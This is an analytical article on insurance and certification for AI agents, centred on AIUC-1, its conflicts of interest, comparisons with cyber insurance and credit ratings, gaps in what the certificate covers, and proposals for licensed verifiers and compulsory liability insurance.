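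Trout and colleagues also describe how malpractice insurers and American anesthesiologists pooled their confidential claims, worked out what was going wrong, and rewarded safer practice with premium cuts of 15 to 25 percent. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. This may be the most useful model for AI because the insurers learned from failures together, but they could do so only after enough claims had accumulated.

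### What happened with cyber insurance

People who sell AI insurance picked those success stories. Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because it also covers fast-changing software that criminals attack. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that cyber insurers kept their data to themselves and used inconsistent wording, and that the insurance pays for only 1 to 10 percent of the economy's cyber losses. Even companies that have it recover just 28 percent of the cost of an average breach. Cyber insurers eventually made safeguards such as multi-factor login a common requirement, but Trout and colleagues think they could have acted much earlier and softened the 2020 and 2021 surge in ransomware.

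They argue that the best cyber insurers do reduce losses. The quarter of large insurers with the lowest losses paid out an average of 29 percent of their premiums, and the gap between them and the worst quarter grew from 53 to 74 percentage points between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware spread. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some insurers land in the top group each year by luck, and others can get there by charging more or turning away risky customers, neither of which makes anyone safer. In a more persuasive German survey, cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy, though businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

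The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that others have overstated how well insurers can govern their customers' behaviour. The AI exclusions illustrate the problem, because a carrier makes money when premiums exceed claims, and it can achieve this by excluding a danger instead of reducing it. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Insurers may therefore prefer to cover a vendor with a good lawyer over one with a good safety engineer.

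### What the flywheel needs

Insurance can make agents safer only if somebody is liable for the harm they cause. American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law clarified who was responsible and required employers to insure their workers. If a vendor's contract with a bank limits what it owes to one year's fees, the vendor's insurer has little to lose from a mistake that costs the bank millions. Harms that nobody can sue over, such as a slow loss of public trust in what agents say, won't affect the premium.

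Premiums also need to differ enough to give vendors a reason to make their agents safer. If every certified vendor pays a similar premium, careful vendors will find the insurance too expensive and leave, while careless ones will find it cheap for the risk they carry, a problem insurers call adverse selection. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, which might pay for a new filter but probably not for rebuilding an agent. Competition could weaken the incentive further, because carriers lose the power to insist on safeguards when they are competing for customers. A vendor that dislikes AIUC's quarterly tests, for example, can now ask Cowbell for a quote.

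Enough vendors also have to buy the insurance. A carrier with ten customers can't tell whether its losses come from bad luck or bad pricing, and it won't learn much about which safeguards work. Trout and colleagues cite a report from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, in which over 90 percent of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Sales will be a better guide to demand, because survey respondents don't have to buy anything.

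### What private insurance can't cover

Trout and colleagues say standalone AI policies cover at most $50 million, and that the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times as much. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If one $50 million policy covered them all and they all failed at once, it would pay about $17 per agent. Trout and colleagues think total cover for a single company could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if insurers cooperate in ways that cyber insurers mostly didn't.

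Insured agents might well fail together, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of the models that businesses build on. A fault at one of them could reach thousands of insured companies at once. The danger is reduced because many vendors keep a second provider as a backup and providers tend to fix flaws quickly. Attacks that could disable agents everywhere have so far been demonstrations. But certification could add another common weakness if hundreds of agents pass the same tests and the tests all miss the same flaw. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

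Trout and colleagues recommend that carriers exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, including its hallucinations. This would protect the carrier, but it could remove much of the coverage a customer thinks it has bought. Suppose the model behind an airline's chatbot invents a discount and the airline's filter fails to catch it. The carrier could blame the model and refuse to pay. To settle the dispute, an investigator might have to run the same question through the model without the airline's software and compare the answers, which is possible only if somebody kept the logs. If a policy has this exclusion, a buyer should read it first.

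Insurance also does little to deter criminals. A higher premium may lead a vendor to strengthen its defences, but the attacker doesn't pay it. Some scholars think ransomware insurance has even encouraged attacks by making victims more able to pay ransoms. Trout and colleagues accept that insurance can't replace law enforcement.

Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover above roughly $50 billion for the largest disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. They propose that the companies developing the most advanced models cover one another by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Each member would have a financial reason to check on the others' safety, as nuclear operators do.

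The government would cover losses beyond the mutual's limit. American nuclear insurance already works this way. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The government has made a modest profit on the scheme. It also backed terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. That support brought insurers back to the market, but it was a straight subsidy, and there is evidence that it encouraged more risk-taking. Government backing for AI insurance could do the same unless developers had to pay for it or meet safety conditions.

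## Can buyers trust a certificate from a company that also profits from the insurance?

An AIUC-1 certificate is useful evidence that somebody examined and attacked a particular agent. It is harder to tell whether the examiners had enough reason to be strict, because AIUC does several jobs that other certification schemes split between separate organizations.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could earn more in the short run by being lenient at each one. A standard that few vendors could meet would bring in few fees, a strict auditor might put vendors off, and a vendor that fails its tests has little reason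 to come back next year.

AIUC acknowledged to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026 that it has a commercial interest in selling assurance. It said that outside auditors assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate. The disagreement is over whether the insurance worsens this conflict of interest or cancels it.

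### The comparison with credit ratings

Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely the organization that issues a bond is to repay it. Before about 1970, investors paid for the ratings, but this was a poor business because other investors could use a rating without paying for it, as Bush explains in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*. Moody's, S&P and Fitch therefore began charging the issuers instead. Issuers could also give the agencies information that the public didn't have.

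But the credit rating agencies now depended on payment from the organizations they were judging. They later misjudged the default risk of products built from subprime mortgages, which Miglionico's *The Disclosure Regime of Credit Rating Agencies* blames on careless work and major conflicts of interest. Zeltser says the payment arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

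AIUC has similar reasons for charging vendors. If one bank paid to have an agent certified, every other bank could rely on the certificate for free. Also, only the vendor can open its code and logs to an auditor. Charging vendors therefore makes sense, but it makes AIUC dependent on them in the same way.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and has invested in AIUC, thinks the real problem with credit ratings was that issuers could threaten to take their business to a more generous agency. Vendors can't yet make quite the same threat, because only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, predicts competing standards for agents, most likely from NIST. A vendor could then choose whichever was easiest to pass.

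### How much would AIUC lose?

Kvist replied to Labenz that insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". He said Moody's had no direct financial stake in its ratings beyond its reputation, whereas AIUC earns less when the agents it insures cause losses.

This is true, but the carrier pays the claims, and AIUC loses only some of its commission. Suppose AIUC charges $100,000 to certify a doubtful agent and receives 20 percent of the carrier's profit, as in the earlier invented example. A $1 million claim would cut its commission by $200,000. If the agent has a one in ten chance of causing such a claim, AIUC loses an average of $20,000 in commission by certifying it, a fifth of the fee. The expected loss would match the fee only if the chance were one in two.

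These numbers could easily be wrong in either direction. If testing used up $80,000 of the fee, AIUC would only break even on the doubtful agent. But a loss would cost AIUC no commission if earlier claims had already wiped out the carrier's profit, or if the vendor never bought AIUC's insurance. Kvist said that the companies wanting certificates "overlap a lot" with those wanting insurance, but Dattani suggested that low-risk products, such as a tool for making advertisements, may not need insurance. AIUC also collects the certification fee before anyone knows whether the agent will cause a loss.

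Mindgard adds that AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums, and that its earnings that depend on losses may be in addition to this commission. Such a commission rewards AIUC for selling more policies, including to riskier vendors.

The threat of losing its carriers is probably a stronger incentive for AIUC. A carrier sees every claim and can stop working with AIUC, while bond investors in 2008 were scattered and often learned about bad ratings too late. Moody's also had its reputation at stake, but AIUC has to keep the trust of a few well-informed insurers instead of a whole market.

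AIUC could settle much of this by publishing how much of its revenue comes from certification and how much from insurance, and what share of certified vendors buy its policies. Those figures matter most, but it would also help to publish the number of agents that fail and the commission terms, including whether AIUC has to return money when a claim arrives late. A low failure rate could mean that the tests are easy, or that applicants are well prepared, since Kvist said AIUC does a gap analysis before signing a contract. These disclosures would let buyers judge AIUC's own conflicts of interest, and AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that outside assessors' conflicts should be transparent.

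### Do the auditors and accountants help?

Using outside auditors partly answers the objection. Schellman says it only assesses and doesn't consult, so it shouldn't end up auditing its own advice. AIUC has been less careful. Dattani said AIUC helped its smallest customer, which had two or three employees at the start, put the required safeguards in place and fix the problems AIUC's tests had found. The customer probably got a safer agent, but AIUC was then assessing its own work. He said this in 2025, before AIUC had announced its first accredited auditor.

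However, the vendor chooses its auditor. Zeltser warns that auditing firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. AIUC checks new auditors through witness audits like Sensiba's, but no outside body oversees how it accredits them. ISO 42001 instead relies on certification bodies with outside accreditation, and a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, now covers those bodies. BSI says the newer standard addresses a shortage of qualified auditors and worries about independence, since many of the British firms offering AI assurance also develop AI.

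A more serious limit is that the auditors don't run the attacks. An honest auditor can confirm that the bank's agent has a filter and that it is switched on, but AIUC decides how hard to attack it. When Labenz asked how AIUC knows when to stop testing, Kvist called it a judgment call, guided by how much assurance buyers want and will pay for. Demanding buyers would push AIUC to make the tests harder, but the vendors pay for the tests and would often be content with easier ones.

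The partnership with the AICPA could make careless audits less likely, because licensed accountants must follow their profession's independence rules and can be disciplined for breaking them. It wouldn't remove AIUC's interest in the outcome unless someone else also ran the tests or decided whether to issue the certificate.

### What the certificate may not cover

Even a strict tester can examine only the system the vendor submits. Zeltser says AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent. This leaves the vendor free to choose which system to submit, and which tools, data and setting the audit covers. A vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about fees and then sell a bank a version that also issues refunds.

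AIUC has since proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board. It describes an agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It also distinguishes the agent from the larger system around it, including the model, instructions, permissions and human approvals. This would make a vague scope easier to spot, but the definition is part of a consultation response and doesn't bind vendors. AIUC says that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular bank has configured its agent properly. Kvist said in 2025 that AIUC was experimenting with certifying individual deployments, with tests that use the bank's own policies. This would address the scope problem much better than a general certificate, though it would presumably cost more.

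Zeltser also objects that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. This matters less for safety, where outside testing is mandatory, than for society. But in the July 2026 version of the standard, three safety requirements are optional: flagging risky outputs for human review (C007), monitoring outputs by type of risk (C008), and letting users pause or redirect the agent (C009).

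The criticism is largely correct for the two society requirements, which cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The core evidence for both is the model developer's own test results, while blocking dangerous requests and monitoring for them are optional. A vendor that builds on another company's model could therefore meet both requirements with that company's paperwork. This may be reasonable for a refund agent, since the developer knows the model's dangerous abilities far better than the vendor does. But the certificate then adds almost nothing to what the developer already reported.

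The agent can also change after the tests. AIUC advises banks to reassess an agent after any important change, such as a new model, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions or a newly discovered threat. AIUC-1 requires less than this. Under E004 and C002, the vendor must approve significant changes and test them internally before release, but no outsider has to test them until the next quarterly round.

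It isn't clear what happens to the certificate if the changed agent then fails a quarterly test. According to Mindgard, AIUC has published no procedure for a failure and no deadline for repairs. If the vendor keeps its certificate while it fixes the agent, a buyer who checks only the certificate won't know that the agent failed.

### Does certification reduce incidents?

No published study links certification to fewer incidents. The founders' figures on failure rates come from staged attacks, and an agent that does better in tests may not cause less harm in actual use.

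A good study would compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones and count what went wrong. It would have to account for careful vendors being more likely to seek certification, and it would need many more vendors than the nine named here. Suppose that one in ten uncertified vendors has a serious incident each year and that certification halves the rate. Researchers would need to follow about 430 vendors in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Counting less serious incidents, which are more frequent, would give an answer sooner, but only if vendors reported them in the same way. The common vocabulary for incidents and near misses that AIUC has recommended would make that easier. In the meantime, AIUC and its carriers could publish claims for the agents they insure, although without a comparison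 group these would be weak evidence of what certification had changed.

### What should a buyer ask to see?

The bank should ask for the full report and check that it describes the agent it is buying. Zeltser recommends looking for the specific agent, tools, model versions and data flows. A report that refers only to "the agent" probably doesn't cover what the bank will use. He also suggests examining the tests behind the safety and society requirements, and asking whether the vendor holds an ISO 42001 certificate.

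The annual certificate can be nearly a year old, so the bank also needs the results of the latest quarterly test. It should ask what has changed since then, which problems remain open and when the vendor expects to fix them. If the agent will handle money, the bank should run its own tests using its fee rules and refund limits. It should also ask whether the vendor bought insurance through AIUC. If it didn't, Kvist's argument about skin in the game doesn't apply to that agent.

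### What does a certificate do in law?

In negligence cases, American courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions, which may mean doing more than its competitors. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, argues that voluntary standards such as NIST's framework can therefore carry legal weight. AIUC-1 might be useful evidence in the same way.

If customers sue the vendor because its agent quoted them the wrong fees, the vendor could offer its certificate as evidence of care. The customers could reply that a careful company would have done more than AIUC-1 requires, so the certificate is unlikely to decide the case by itself. It could even hurt the vendor if a quarterly test had found the fault and the vendor hadn't fixed it.

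Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current American law, AI developers are generally liable only when they omit a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. The more vendors adopt a safeguard from AIUC-1, the easier it becomes for a plaintiff to argue that the safeguard is well established and that an uncertified vendor is liable for omitting it.

The certificate doesn't show compliance with the European Union's AI Act either. Mindgard notes that AIUC-1 and the Act overlap, so a vendor can reuse some of its evidence but must still meet the law's requirements. AIUC-1's requirement E012 requires a company to identify the laws that apply to it and document how it plans to comply, which doesn't prove that it does. AIUC also says that a bank remains responsible for its own agents even when it has outside assurance.

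### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

The government could instead license the organizations that check AI companies. It would decide what counts as safe enough, and the licensed organizations would compete to check whether companies meet that level. The main proposals cover developers of the most advanced models, not vendors of banking agents, but they raise the same question of who should do the checking.

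California's SB 813 is the best-known example. As originally proposed, it would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state. In a version from early 2026, a state commission designated the verifiers, according to AI Law Wiki's *California SB 813 AI Safety Commission 2026*. Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) says that the bill failed this session, but LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that on August 30 the Assembly passed it 67 to 6 and the Senate agreed to the final version 39 to 0. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as signed into law, but with a date four days before those votes. The legislature has passed the bill, but the signature remains unconfirmed. Anyone relying on the law should check whether the final text still protects developers from lawsuits.

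Other governments are trying versions of the idea. Weil reports that Connecticut has created a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* reports that Fathom, the nonprofit that backed SB 813, wants certified companies to receive a rebuttable presumption, which means a court would assume the company had taken proper care unless the other side proved otherwise.

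Licensing would separate two of AIUC's jobs by having the government set the goals and licensed verifiers test whether they are met. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for this separation and for rules to keep verifiers financially independent. But Weil objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers, an arrangement that went wrong with credit ratings. The government could revoke a verifier's license for being too lenient, but it would have to detect the leniency first.

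Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would have to pay the claims from its own capital, so it would lose much more than AIUC loses in commission. Developers also couldn't get the certificate without buying the insurance. A company like AIUC could still do the testing, but it would work for an insurer whose own capital is at risk.

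Compulsory insurance would also give carriers power over who can operate. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals. When tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't get it, Iran's exports fell sharply. Many carriers are now excluding AI from their policies, so a strict requirement could shut out careful companies along with reckless ones. An insurer's losses also stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to worry about the largest disasters.

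AIUC's position is closer to Weil's than to the original SB 813. Dattani said he supports policies that encourage best practices and outside oversight, but he criticized SB 813 for not making companies own the risks they create. He opposed legal safe harbours, rules that protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, when they give out "too many free passes". He also thought the riskiest deployments, especially those that could harm outsiders, should have insurance. This follows from the founders' theory, since insurance can't reward safety if nobody is liable for harm. Liability would also be good for AIUC's business, because a vendor that nobody can sue has little reason to buy a policy. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) also lists AIUC among the funders of AVERI, an institute that wants outside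 auditors to examine the most advanced AI models.
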